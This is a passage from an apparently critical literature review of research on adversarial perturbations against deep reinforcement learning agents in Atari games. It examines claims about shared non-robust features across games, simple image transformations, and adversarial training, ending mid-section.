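The agents in the main experiments are DDQN agents that learn with prioritised replay, which revisits the moves on which the network's error was largest. For each test, Korkmaz computed a perturbation with the Carlini-Wagner or the elastic-net method, rescaled it to a fixed L2 length κ, and added it to the screens that an agent saw. The length κ is small enough for Gaussian noise of that length to do little harm. The tests differ in where the direction comes from:

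- *A new direction in each state.* This is the usual attack and serves as a baseline.
- *One direction for a whole episode.* It comes from one randomly chosen state, and the agent sees it added to every state of a different episode.
- *One direction from another game.* It comes from a random state of one game and goes into every state of another.
- *One direction from another training algorithm.* The game may be the same or different.

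Korkmaz reports the damage as an *impact*:

$$\text{Impact}=\frac{\text{Score}_{\max}-\text{Score}_{\text{set}}}{\text{Score}_{\max}-\text{Score}_{\min}}$$

Here Score<sub>max</sub> is the agent's ordinary score, Score<sub>set</sub> is its score in the test, and Score<sub>min</sub> is its score if it always takes the worst possible action. For example, if a Pong agent's score falls from 21 to 0 and the worst possible score is −21, the impact is 0.5. The figures below are averages over ten episodes.

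| Source of the direction | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state, elastic-net | 0.646 | 0.821 | 0.098 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.995 |
| Each state, Carlini-Wagner | 0.694 | 0.876 | 0.038 | 0.646 | 0.334 | 1.000 |
| One state, elastic-net | 0.764 | 0.961 | 0.612 | 0.980 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
| One state, Carlini-Wagner | 0.118 | 0.649 | 0.019 | 0.956 | 0.228 | 1.000 |
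| Another game, elastic-net | 0.496 | 0.816 | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.312 | 0.946 |
| Another game, Carlini-Wagner | 0.022 | 0.919 | 0.304 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.966 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.045 |

In the elastic-net results, a direction from a single screen of another game has an impact of 0.31 to 0.99, while the impact of noise never exceeds 0.08. Two unrelated directions in so many dimensions would be almost perpendicular, and a direction from another game should then do no more harm than noise. It does much more, so the agents must have something in common.

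The Carlini-Wagner results are much less consistent. In BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, directions from another game have no more impact than noise. The difference is clearest in CrazyClimber, where a direction from the game itself has an impact of 0.956 and one from another game only 0.036. The effect of the first direction is therefore specific to that game or that agent. In JamesBond, the Carlini-Wagner direction from the game's own agent has less impact than noise, so it is not a high-sensitivity direction.

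A direction can do harm in two games even if the directions to which the two agents are most sensitive are not very similar. In the linear example, noise of length 10 changes the lead by about 0.17, so it overturns a lead of 0.5 on fewer than two screens in a thousand. An experimenter who chose κ by Korkmaz's rule could therefore use a step of length 10. At that length, a direction from another game with a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to the "up" vector raises the score of "up" by 0.6, which is enough to change the action. Korkmaz writes that high-sensitivity directions "correlate strongly" across states, but the experiments measure damage, not the angles between directions. The paper also does not give κ, so readers cannot calculate how similar the directions must be to cause the damage.

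The paper also doesn't identify the other game behind the figures in the table. If Korkmaz chose the most harmful of several, the figures overstate typical transfer. A separate chart pairs all six games with one another. RoadRunner stands out because its directions do harm in other games and directions from other games do harm in RoadRunner. In half of the games, a direction from a different game does about as much damage as one from the game itself, or more. Shared features don't easily explain this, because a direction computed from an agent's own network could exploit both the features it shares with other agents and those it doesn't. The result would be less surprising if some agents were fragile in many directions.

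### Why sparse directions travel better

The gap between the two methods suggests another explanation. Both search the same network for a small harmful change, and Korkmaz gives the results the same L2 length. Elastic-net perturbations alter fewer pixels, so they must alter each one more. A perturbation of length 1 changes each value by 0.006 if spread evenly over all 28,224 input values, but by 0.1 if spread evenly over only 100. A person could well see a change of 0.1, which is about 25 steps on the usual scale of 255.

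The few-pixel perturbations of Huang and colleagues, one of which added a false ball, also transferred well within a single game. Elastic-net directions may work across games because they add small marks, which affect any agent trained to follow small objects. The agents would then share a feature, but it would be one that people also use.

Gaussian noise cannot test this possibility because it changes the whole screen. A better control would move the altered pixels of each elastic-net perturbation to random places, keeping the perturbation's length, the number of altered pixels and the change to each. If the rearranged perturbation did as much harm as the original, the direction itself would hardly matter. Korkmaz does not report such a control.

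*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that Atari frames lack the noise, occlusion and lighting changes found in photographs, which increases the risk of overfitting. An agent that has only seen clean screens may fail on almost any unfamiliar pattern. The researchers therefore trained their agents with random noise before testing whether perturbations transferred. In Korkmaz's experiments the agents do withstand noise of length κ, which partly addresses this concern, but they may never have encountered anything like a few scattered bright dots.

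### Pushes towards one action

In JamesBond, a new elastic-net perturbation tailored to each state has an impact of only 0.098, while one fixed direction has an impact of 0.612 and a direction from another game 0.910. Korkmaz explains that tailored perturbations make the agent choose different actions from state to state, whereas a fixed one keeps pushing it towards action 12, which does not move it far enough to jump over obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the constant push leaves the agent stuck in a place where almost any other action would free it. The impact therefore depends heavily on how much repeating an action harms the agent's performance in a given game, as well as on how sensitive the network is.

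Korkmaz then measured these pushes by comparing the action the agent took in each perturbed state with the action it would have taken without the perturbation. Among the states where the two actions differ, the table gives the share in which the agent switched to one particular type of action.

| Game | Action type | Share of changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| CrazyClimber | 1 | 70.8% |
| BankHeist | 16 | 38.0% |
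| JamesBond | 12 | 34.5% |
| RoadRunner | 4 and 12, both of which move left | 27.9% |
| TimePilot | 1 | 18.5% |

Korkmaz argues that if a direction pushes an agent towards the same action in many different states, this is evidence that the direction is a non-robust feature the agent uses to decide on that action. The absence of a consistent push would not rule out a non-robust feature, since an agent may respond to the same pattern with different actions in different states.

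The pushes are not very consistent. CrazyClimber is the only game where most of the changed actions go to one type. In RoadRunner, two of the 18 actions receive 27.9% of the changes, well above the 11% or so that an even spread would give them. But Korkmaz picked those two from a chart of where the changes went, and the largest shares in such a chart always exceed the average. In BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, much of the shift is from one particular action to one other, which could just mean that the network often assigns those two actions similar values.

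The figure for CrazyClimber is probably too high as well. A stuck agent sees nearly the same screen repeatedly, so the same change of action counts many times. In RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot, the actions the agent would have taken without the perturbation remain much the same as in ordinary play, so the figures for these games are more trustworthy. They are also lower, between 18.5% and 34.5%.

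Even a perfectly consistent push would give little reason to prefer one explanation over the other, because we would expect the same push from a predictive feature and from a fault in a nearly linear network. In the linear example, the weight vector for "up" pushes the agent towards "up" on every screen, even when 99% of the vector lies on the black border. Image classifiers show the same pattern. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) note in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that a single perturbation designed to cause errors on many images, without targeting a particular wrong label, generally pushes most of them towards one common label.

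A direct test would use unaltered screens. For a direction *v* that pushes the agent towards action *b*, an experimenter could calculate how strongly *v* is present in each ordinary screen *s*, as the sum of the products of their pixel values:

$$f(s)=\langle v,s\rangle$$

Because the emulator can save and restore a game, an experimenter could play on from the same state twice, once starting with *b* and once with another action, and see whether *b* yields more reward when *f*(*s*) is high. If it does, *v* carries useful information about how to act. Korkmaz reports no such measurement, so the paper shows that the policy is sensitive to *v* but not that *v* is a feature.

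### Transfer to adversarially trained agents

Korkmaz also applied directions from standard DDQN agents to SA-DDQN agents. The table gives the impact on the SA-DDQN agent in each game.

| Game | Gaussian noise | DDQN agent, same game | DDQN agent, another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

For at least RoadRunner and Pong, the directions from another game came from CrazyClimber. An attacker could evidently seriously harm an agent trained with the SA-DDQN defence without access to its weights or to any agent that plays the same game.

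The experiment shows that some directions harm both standard and adversarially trained agents. It does not show that the two "share the exact same high-sensitivity directions", as Korkmaz concludes. To show that, one would also have to compute the directions from SA-DDQN agents and compare the two sets. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with a 2021 paper in which Korkmaz wrote that adversarial training creates sensitivity to a *new* set of non-robust features. Both kinds of agent could share some weaknesses and differ in others, but then neither "new" nor "exact same" would be fully accurate.

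If Korkmaz's Pong agent had the same certificates as the Pong agents of Zhang and colleagues, the harmful direction must have changed some pixels by more than 1/255, which a limit on L2 length permits. The maps showed that Korkmaz's agent depended more on a few pixels, and this could then explain the collapse even if the two agents share no feature.

In RoadRunner, the direction from CrazyClimber did more damage than the one from RoadRunner itself. Again, this would be strange if the directions worked by manipulating features that agents learn from their own game.

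In a further test on four versions of DDQN in Pong, a direction computed from one version had an impact of 1.0 on all four, and directions from another game had impacts between 0.966 and 0.995. Korkmaz concludes that differences of architecture do not matter, but the versions differ little in how they process the screen. Prioritised replay changes only which moves the network trains on most. The "duelling" design changes the last layers, which estimate the value of the state separately from the advantage of each action, and keeps the same convolutional layers. Pong is also a poor game for this comparison, because its agents collapse under nearly every direction in the study, so the results could not show a difference between versions.

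### What the agents have in common

Whether a pattern is useful depends on the task. Two networks that classify the same photographs would naturally benefit from the same faint patterns. Pong and CrazyClimber have different images, actions and rewards, so a pattern that helps in one has no obvious reason to help in the other. The claim that different games share non-robust features therefore needs more support than the same claim about two classifiers trained on one dataset. It could be true if, for instance, faint traces of movement indicate danger in many games. But the agents also have several other things in common that could explain why they share directions.

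The agents all see shrunken greyscale screens, and their networks have the same basic design. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) analyses simplified, linear convolutional networks mathematically and hypothesises that the design itself makes real ones sensitive to the single waves of a Fourier transform. Experiments on classifiers confirmed the sensitivity. The researchers then used the waves to build perturbations that work on many images, without access to a network's weights. If convolution causes this sensitivity, agents will share these directions even when their games have nothing in common.

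An agent whose convolutional layers have learned nothing would help separate the two explanations. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Breakout agents whose convolutional filters are random and stay fixed throughout training. Two of them scored about 303 and 351, but both scores fell to about 26 with sticky actions, so these agents may mostly have memorised a sequence of moves. One could still compute directions from such agents and add them to the screens of ordinary agents in other games. If the directions did as much harm as those from fully trained networks, learned features in the convolutional layers could not be the reason.

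Perturbations that fool an image classifier can work about as well when they are learned from a different kind of picture. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) tested perturbations learned from paintings or comics on classifiers of ImageNet photographs. With a limit of 7 brightness steps out of 255, perturbations learned from comics fooled the VGG-16 classifier on 99.2% of photographs, those learned from paintings on 95.3%, and those learned from ImageNet itself on 98.6%. The comparison with games is only partial, because these attacks had access to the classifier they targeted, while Korkmaz changes both the pictures and the network. Still, the classifier's own weaknesses seem a more plausible explanation for these figures than features shared by comics and photographs.

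In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post for the Montreal research institute Mila, Korkmaz reports that the damage a direction from one game does in another is uncorrelated with how similar the two games look. The similarity measure compares how a trained image network responds to the two screens, and it tracks human judgement fairly well. The lack of correlation slightly favours an explanation based on the networks over one based on patterns in the games' pictures, since games that look alike might be expected to share more of those patterns. The evidence is weak because non-robust features are by definition patterns that people do not use, so games could share them without looking alike.

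Researchers have also described shared directions in image classifiers geometrically. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports single perturbations that fool a classifier on most images and also work on other networks. It suggests that the boundaries between a classifier's labels run in similar directions around different images, so a small set of directions crosses many of them. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved that small perturbations of this kind exist if the boundaries curve in the same way along shared directions. This leaves open whether the data or the design of the network gives the boundaries that shape.

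### The same inference tested on classifiers

Park and colleagues tested whether a direction shared by many inputs is a useful feature for classifiers. They used ImageNet photographs grouped into ten classes and repeated the relabelling experiment with random target labels. In one version, each image received its own perturbation towards the target, while in the other, all images with the same target received the same *universal* perturbation. They then trained new networks on each set and tested them on ordinary photographs.

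Networks reached 74.5% accuracy when trained on individual perturbations but only 23.2% when trained on universal ones, compared with about 10% for guessing. Park and colleagues also varied how many images each universal perturbation had to work on.

| Images used to compute each perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of new networks | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

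Park and colleagues found that a new network generally learned less from perturbations that had to cover a wider range of images. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to separately trained classifiers. Korkmaz, by contrast, treats a direction that works in more states and games as stronger evidence of a feature. The cases differ in that Korkmaz computed each direction in a single state and then found that it worked elsewhere, while Park and colleagues fitted theirs to many images at once. Still, their result shows that how widely a perturbation works is a poor indicator of how much useful information it contains.

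Shared directions may still carry features. An accuracy of 23.2% is well above chance, although the random targets allow some information about visible features to leak in, as in the original experiment. The universal perturbations also looked more meaningful to people than individual ones. When magnified, they contained shapes like dogs' heads and birds, and the patches with the most recognisable shapes fooled the classifier most often. Universal perturbations still had some effect after a shift of several pixels, while individual ones stopped working when shifted by more than eight. If agents' shared directions are similar, some of them may consist of patterns that people would recognise. These would be features, but not the kind that Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

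*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an analysis that takes a more favourable view of universal perturbations. A classifier's output for a perturbed image closely resembled its output for the perturbation alone, and had little in common with its output for the clean image. The researchers concluded that the perturbation contains more dominant features than the image. The result shows that the perturbation controls the output, but a brightened border could do the same, so it is not evidence that the perturbation's pattern helps to label real photographs.

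### The search for a replication

As of October 2026, no other research group appears to have published a replication of the cross-game experiment. The work also appeared at NeurIPS under a second title, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Directions Across MDPs*. "Directions" is more accurate than "Features" in the original title, because Korkmaz measured directions, but Korkmaz still argues in the abstract for shared non-robust features. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023), a follow-up that Korkmaz co-wrote, restates as a finding that adversarially trained agents learn similar non-robust features, citing the earlier papers.

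The closest independent evidence comes from *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023), which aimed to prove that someone had stolen a trained agent. Tekgul and Asokan looked for a fixed perturbation, called a mask, that makes one agent and its copies go wrong in the same way but does not do this to separately trained agents. Their search pushes the target agent away from its usual actions while penalising any such effect on five other agents with the same network design and training algorithm. Nakkiran did something similar with classifiers.

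They found such masks for DQN, A2C and PPO agents in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, changing each pixel by at most 0.05. On masked screens, copies of the target agent almost always chose the same action as the original, while separately trained agents did so less than half the time on average. A direction can therefore work in many states of a game and still depend largely on one agent's weights, so sharing across states alone does not show that the direction reflects a feature of the game.

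Tekgul and Asokan also computed masks without the penalty, which brings the test closer to Korkmaz's. In Pong, they compared the target agent's actions on masked screens with those of other agents trained by the same algorithm. One of these behaved more like the target than the rest did, and Tekgul and Asokan report its results separately.

| Algorithm | Agreement with the most similar agent | Average agreement with the rest |
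|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| DQN | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| PPO | 0.56 | 0.56 |

If all the agents had learned the same fragile pattern as a sign to move up, a mask that adds the pattern should make them all move up. This may have happened to some extent with PPO. With DQN, the closest of these algorithms to the one Korkmaz used, most agents almost never chose the same action. However, several buttons in Pong have the same effect, so agents that moved the same way may have been counted as choosing different actions. Low agreement also doesn't mean that the mask was harmless, because two agents can both play badly in different ways. The results could therefore be consistent with Korkmaz's damage figures and still be evidence against the explanation that the agents learned the same pattern.

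Tekgul and Asokan also tested what adversarial training does to a direction by using RADIAL-DQN to further train a copy of a DQN agent that plays Pong. The copy's ordinary score did not fall, but its agreement with the original on masked screens was only 0.04, compared with 0.90 after ordinary further training. The effect was weaker in Ms. Pac-Man, where agreement was 0.59 for the best adversarially trained agent. Tekgul and Asokan had chosen masks that did not transfer, so the result does not contradict the damage to SA-DDQN agents. But it shows that adversarial training can remove a direction to which an agent was highly sensitive, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that ordinarily and adversarially trained agents have exactly the same directions.

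*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides less direct evidence about transfer. It describes an attacker that learns a strategy in one Atari game and computes the perturbations with standard methods. The attacker nearly always did worse when the researchers moved it to other games, in some cases by as much as 90%, and they concluded that it needs retraining for each new game. They transferred a strategy rather than a direction in the input, so the attack could fail to transfer even if the games shared directions.

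*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) covers robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. The researchers computed one fixed perturbation for each of five training methods and tried it on the other four. In a task called Can, the perturbation from a diffusion policy, which generates its movements by gradually removing noise, cut the success rate of a simple imitation policy to 1%, compared with 72% under random noise. The simple policy's perturbation cut the diffusion policy's success rate from 99% to 31%. But in a task called Square, the diffusion policy still succeeded 93% of the time under the simple policy's perturbation, and in a third task, Lift, most of the perturbations hardly affected policies trained by other methods. Transfer was this uneven even though all of these policies were trained on the same task as the policy that supplied the perturbation, which should make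 transfer easier. The broad transfer between Atari games therefore needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

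## Slight rotations, blur and brightness changes

The directions in the previous section all came from an agent's network, though sometimes that agent played another game. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tried changes that need no network, such as rotating the whole screen by a degree or two. These changes ruined the play of standard DDQN agents about as thoroughly as computed perturbations did. Korkmaz concludes that high-sensitivity directions are abundant and that adversarially trained agents are less robust than standard ones. However, the collapse in play may only show that the agents had never seen such screens, and the evidence on whether adversarial training makes agents less robust is mixed.

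### Six changes and a measure of visual distance

Korkmaz applied six kinds of change to every screen the agent saw:

- *Brightness and contrast.* A pixel of brightness *s* becomes α*s* + β.
- *Blur.* Each pixel takes the median brightness of the 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 block around it.
- *Rotation.* The screen turns about its centre by 1.4 to 5 degrees.
- *Shift.* The screen moves by up to two pixels along each axis.
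- *Perspective.* The screen stretches as if the viewer stood slightly to one side, and no corner moves more than one to three pixels.
- *Compression.* A discrete cosine transform, which JPEG files also use, discards fine detail and leaves faint blocks and ripples.

The settings differ between games, and some are not slight. In JamesBond, α is 0.9 and β is 20, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255, so black becomes a very dark grey and white hardly changes. In Riverraid, α is 2.4 and β is −275, which turns every pixel darker than about 115 black, so a dark object on a dark background would vanish.

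Korkmaz also loosened the definition of a high-sensitivity direction. The 2022 version required that a random step of equal length do little harm. The 2023 version requires only that the altered screen look similar to the original and that the return fall below a set fraction of its usual value. A network that fails on any unfamiliar picture would have high-sensitivity directions under the 2023 definition.

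To measure how similar two screens look, Korkmaz used LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It feeds both pictures to a trained image network and compares the activations at several layers:

$$d(s,\hat s)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l\odot\big(y^l_{hw}(s)-y^l_{hw}(\hat s)\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here *y*ˡ is the list of normalised activations at one position in layer *l*, *H* and *W* are the layer's height and width, and *w*ₗ gives each channel a fixed weight. The weights were learned from people's judgements of which images look more alike, as *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) explains. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. As a rough guide to scale, the distance was usually between 0 and 0.1 when raters in *Bridging the Gap Between Computational Photography and Visual Recognition* (2019) saw little change in a picture.

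LPIPS is more reliable for ranking images by similarity than for measuring how similar they are. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) used it in place of human raters to judge whether images that a network treats as the same also look the same. LPIPS ranked the networks much as people did, but for one network the match rate was 38.8% with human raters and only 4.0% with LPIPS.

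This evidence comes from photographs, which are very different from Atari screens. Most of an Atari screen is flat, and a few pixels can decide the game. Because LPIPS averages over positions, a small object that appears or disappears barely changes it. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that redraws the screen, for example by adding a car to the road in Freeway. The average distance from the true screen was 0.0008, less than half the paper's figure for a perturbation of 1/255 per pixel. Some of the redrawn screens may have changed very little, but a player would immediately notice an extra car.

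### The damage to standard agents

Each cell gives the impact and then the visual distance.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.982 / 0.066 | 0.451 / 0.262 | 0.995 / 0.613 | 0.928 / 0.271 | 0.567 / 0.134 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 / 0.031 | 0.913 / 0.011 | 1.000 / 0.219 | 0.951 / 0.215 | 0.663 / 0.105 |
| Blur | 0.979 / 0.167 | 0.635 / 0.071 | 1.000 / 0.035 | 0.946 / 0.144 | 0.589 / 0.201 |
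| Rotation | 0.997 / 0.052 | 0.635 / 0.028 | 0.990 / 0.102 | 0.942 / 0.042 | 0.581 / 0.102 |
| Shift | 0.985 / 0.049 | 0.865 / 0.065 | 1.000 / 0.246 | 0.935 / 0.095 | 0.623 / 0.117 |
| Compression | 0.980 / 0.024 | 0.884 / 0.133 | 0.962 / 0.251 | 0.803 / 0.225 | 0.578 / 0.159 |
| Perspective | 0.998 / 0.040 | 0.865 / 0.012 | 0.996 / 0.014 | 0.968 / 0.042 | 0.624 / 0.044 |

In 27 of the 30 comparisons, the simple change looks more like the original screen than the computed perturbation does. The gap is largest in Pong, where a perspective change at a distance of 0.014 does the same damage as the Carlini-Wagner perturbation at 0.613. In JamesBond, a mild brightness change does twice as much damage as the computed one. The three exceptions are blur in BankHeist and blur and compression in TimePilot. In BankHeist, blur has a distance of 0.167, against 0.066 for the computed perturbation. Distances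 for blur may be less reliable than the others. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) reports that for Gaussian blur, the features of an ordinary image classifier tracked human ratings slightly better than LPIPS did.

The rotation figures for TimePilot look wrong. The distance and its standard error match Pong's to four decimal places, and the raw score that Korkmaz reports implies an impact of about 0.67.

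A bigger problem is that Korkmaz's computed perturbations in Pong were probably far larger than they had to be. The Carlini-Wagner method is supposed to find small changes, but a distance of 0.613 is very large. Changing each pixel by 1/255 is enough to make a standard Pong agent lose every point. In Freeway, Sun and colleagues measured a distance of 0.0018 for perturbations of that size and 0.167 for perturbations 15 times as large, though distances from different games and papers are only roughly comparable.

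With smaller perturbations, the ranking can reverse. In Freeway, Sun and colleagues measured a distance of 0.035 for a one-degree rotation and 0.074 for a one-pixel shift, about 20 and 40 times the distance for a 1/255 perturbation. The rotation and the shift lowered their standard agent's score from 34 to about 26, whereas the 1/255 attack of Zhang and colleagues lowered a standard agent's score to zero. Computed perturbations therefore appear to be both harder to see and more harmful in Freeway. Sun and colleagues add that people can easily spot the 3-degree rotation that Korkmaz used in Pong.

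Simple changes have an important practical advantage for an attacker because they require neither the network's weights nor a new calculation for each frame. But their settings still have to suit the game, and finding the right ones presumably takes some trial and error on an agent.

### Do adversarially trained agents cope worse?

Korkmaz then applied the same changes, at the same settings, to agents trained with SA-DDQN and RADIAL. The table gives the impacts.

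| Change | BankHeist: standard | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: standard | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
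| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |

Almost every agent's performance collapses under almost every change, so these figures are not enough to judge which training method is better. The one large difference favours SA-DDQN, which blur hardly affects in BankHeist, while the standard agent loses nearly all of its performance. The collapses do not violate any guarantee, because the certificates only cover pixel changes of up to 1/255. A rotation of 1.4 degrees moves the corners of an 84 by 84 screen by about 1.5 pixels, which can change a pixel at the edge of an object by far more than that.

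Korkmaz's better evidence comes from varying the strength of each change. Setting β anywhere between 3.1 and 20 ruined the adversarially trained agent's play but barely affected the standard agent. Korkmaz reports that standard agents were also more robust over a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression. If β is again on the 0–255 scale, 3.1 is about three times the change SA-DDQN trains against. The result is plausible, since the SA-DDQN agent that Tekgul and colleagues attacked in Pong also failed once the changes were large enough.

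A weighted sum shows how adversarial training could cause this. Suppose a standard network adds up 100 pixels, half with weights of +0.1 and half with weights of -0.1, while an adversarially trained network uses only 20 pixels, all with weights of +0.1. Changing each pixel by 1/255 in the worst direction moves the first total by 0.039 and the second by only 0.008. Brightening every pixel by 20/255 does not move the first total, because the weights cancel, but it moves the second by 0.157. The second network is sensitive to brightness because it lost the negative weights that cancelled it out, not because it learned a new fragile pattern.

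Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training gains robustness at high frequencies but loses it at low ones, as Yin and colleagues found with image classifiers. In Korkmaz's Fourier analysis, computed perturbations add energy at high frequencies, while brightness and perspective changes affect low ones. The SA-DDQN agent's resistance to blur in BankHeist is consistent with this, because blur mainly removes high frequencies.

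Sun and colleagues independently tested four of the changes on a standard DQN agent and an SA-DDQN agent, and got different results. They also tested a defence called DMBP, which uses a diffusion model to redraw each altered screen before it reaches the agent. The table gives game scores. Without any change, the standard agent scored 34.1 in Freeway and 21 in Pong.

| Change | Freeway: standard | SA-DDQN | DMBP | Pong: standard | SA-DDQN | DMBP |
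|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 23 | 25 | 27.2 | −21 | 11 | 20 |
| Blur | 18 | 27 | 33.2 | −21 | −20 | 20 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 | −20 | −18 | 14.6 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 26 | 24 | 27.2 | −21 | −21 | 17.8 |

SA-DDQN did better than standard training in five of the eight comparisons and worse in two. The results differ most from Korkmaz's for brightness and contrast in Pong, where Korkmaz's SA-DDQN agent collapsed completely but the SA-DDQN agent here still won. The changes may have differed in strength, or the two agents may have turned out differently in training. Adversarial training evidently makes some agents more fragile under some changes, but not as a general rule.

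Korkmaz has nonetheless stated it as one. A 2021 workshop paper is titled *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies*, and Korkmaz's review, *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), repeats the claim. The short 2024 paper mentioned earlier, listed by NeurIPS as *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, reprints the 2023 curves and argues that standard agents generalise substantially better. The repetition adds no new evidence. "Generalisation" is also a broad word for these experiments, which alter the picture of a game the agent already knows and do not test it on new levels or tasks.

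### Unfamiliar screens or fragile patterns

The agents in these experiments trained on screens that never rotated, shifted or changed in brightness. In Pong, the agent's paddle moves up and down but always stays in the same columns. The last layers of an Atari network have separate weights for each position, so a sideways shift can move the paddle to a position whose weights were never trained on a paddle, much like the weights for the black border described earlier. The agent can therefore fail even if it relies only on the ball and the paddles, which people also use.

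The scores cannot rule out this explanation. Accuracy on the handwritten 3s and 7s was far below chance, a sign that the classifier was being misled rather than guessing. In Pong, an agent that presses buttons at random loses almost every point, so a score of −21 could mean either that the altered screen misleads the agent or that it just leaves the agent guessing. A better test would use a game in which random play scores well above the minimum and check whether the agent does worse than random.

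The results for DMBP suggest that the standard agents' skills are intact. The diffusion model had trained only on clean screens, yet using it to redraw the altered ones raised Pong scores from about −21 to between 14.6 and 20. After further training on randomly rotated or shifted screens, the model also handled the larger changes that Korkmaz used. Pong scores were 20 under the 3-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other. These results fit the idea that the agent fails because the screen is unfamiliar. But redrawing the screen could also restore a faint predictive pattern, so the results do not rule out fragile features as the cause.

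### Training on varied images

If unfamiliarity is the cause, training the agent on altered images should help. This technique, called *data augmentation*, is harder to use with agents than with classifiers. A classifier's label stays correct when the image is rotated, but an agent that learns Q-values estimates its training target from the next screen, so altering that screen as well makes the target less reliable.

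Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called SADA. It trains two networks, a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor that chooses actions. The critic must give the same value for a screen *o* and its altered version, and the target comes only from the unaltered next screen *o*′:

$$Q(o,a)\ \text{and}\ Q(\mathrm{aug}(o),a)\ \longrightarrow\ r+\gamma\,Q(o',a')$$

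The actor sometimes receives an altered screen when it chooses an action, but the critic always evaluates that action using the unaltered screen. An earlier method, SVEA, alters the screen only for the critic and relies on the shared convolutional layers to make the actor robust as well. This works fairly well for colour changes, which those layers can learn to ignore, but badly for rotations and shifts, which still change the layers' output and so give the actor inputs it never trained on.

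Almuzairee and colleagues tested the methods on six simulated control tasks, such as making a figure walk or balancing a pole. They extended a benchmark from *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020), in which agents train in one fixed setting and are then tested with new colours or video backgrounds. The table shows scores averaged over the six tasks, on the harder version of each test. The baseline agent, DrQ, trained with only small random shifts. The other agents trained with strong rotations and shifts for the first two rows, and with strong changes to colours and backgrounds for the last two.

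| Test | DrQ | Every image altered | SVEA | SADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 160 | 507 | 254 | 760 |
| Shift | 182 | 419 | 310 | 680 |
| Colour | 400 | 739 | 778 | 846 |
| Video background | 72 | 408 | 395 | 512 |

Training on varied images removes much of the damage, particularly for rotation and shift. SADA also learned the unaltered tasks about as fast as DrQ. But simply altering every training image can hurt performance. When the training mixed all the kinds of alteration, this approach scored 228 in the walking task under mild colour changes, compared with 582 for DrQ. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that agents need strong augmentation to handle new colours and backgrounds. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020) found augmentation promising, but found that better methods of learning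 representations were not enough on their own.

These results come from simulated robots, not Atari agents, and the training changes were broadly similar to the test changes. Still, they make unfamiliarity the simpler explanation for much of the collapse under rotations and shifts. They do not completely rule out fragile features, because an agent that relied on a pattern that rotation destroys would also learn to do without it if trained on rotated screens. Attacking augmented agents with computed perturbations could test for a connection. If rotations and computed perturbations disrupt the same fragile patterns, training on rotated screens should also give some protection against perturbations of 1/255.

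## Measuring fragile directions from gradients and curvature

The experiments so far changed an agent's screen and recorded what happened to its actions or its score. Two methods from 2023 and 2024 instead measure how the agent's network responds to small changes to the screens it sees. One collects gradients from a whole run and finds the direction they have most in common. The other uses the curvature of the network's output around a single screen to detect whether someone has perturbed that screen. Both measure real properties of the network, but neither can show that it has learned a non-robust feature.

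### The direction most common to a run

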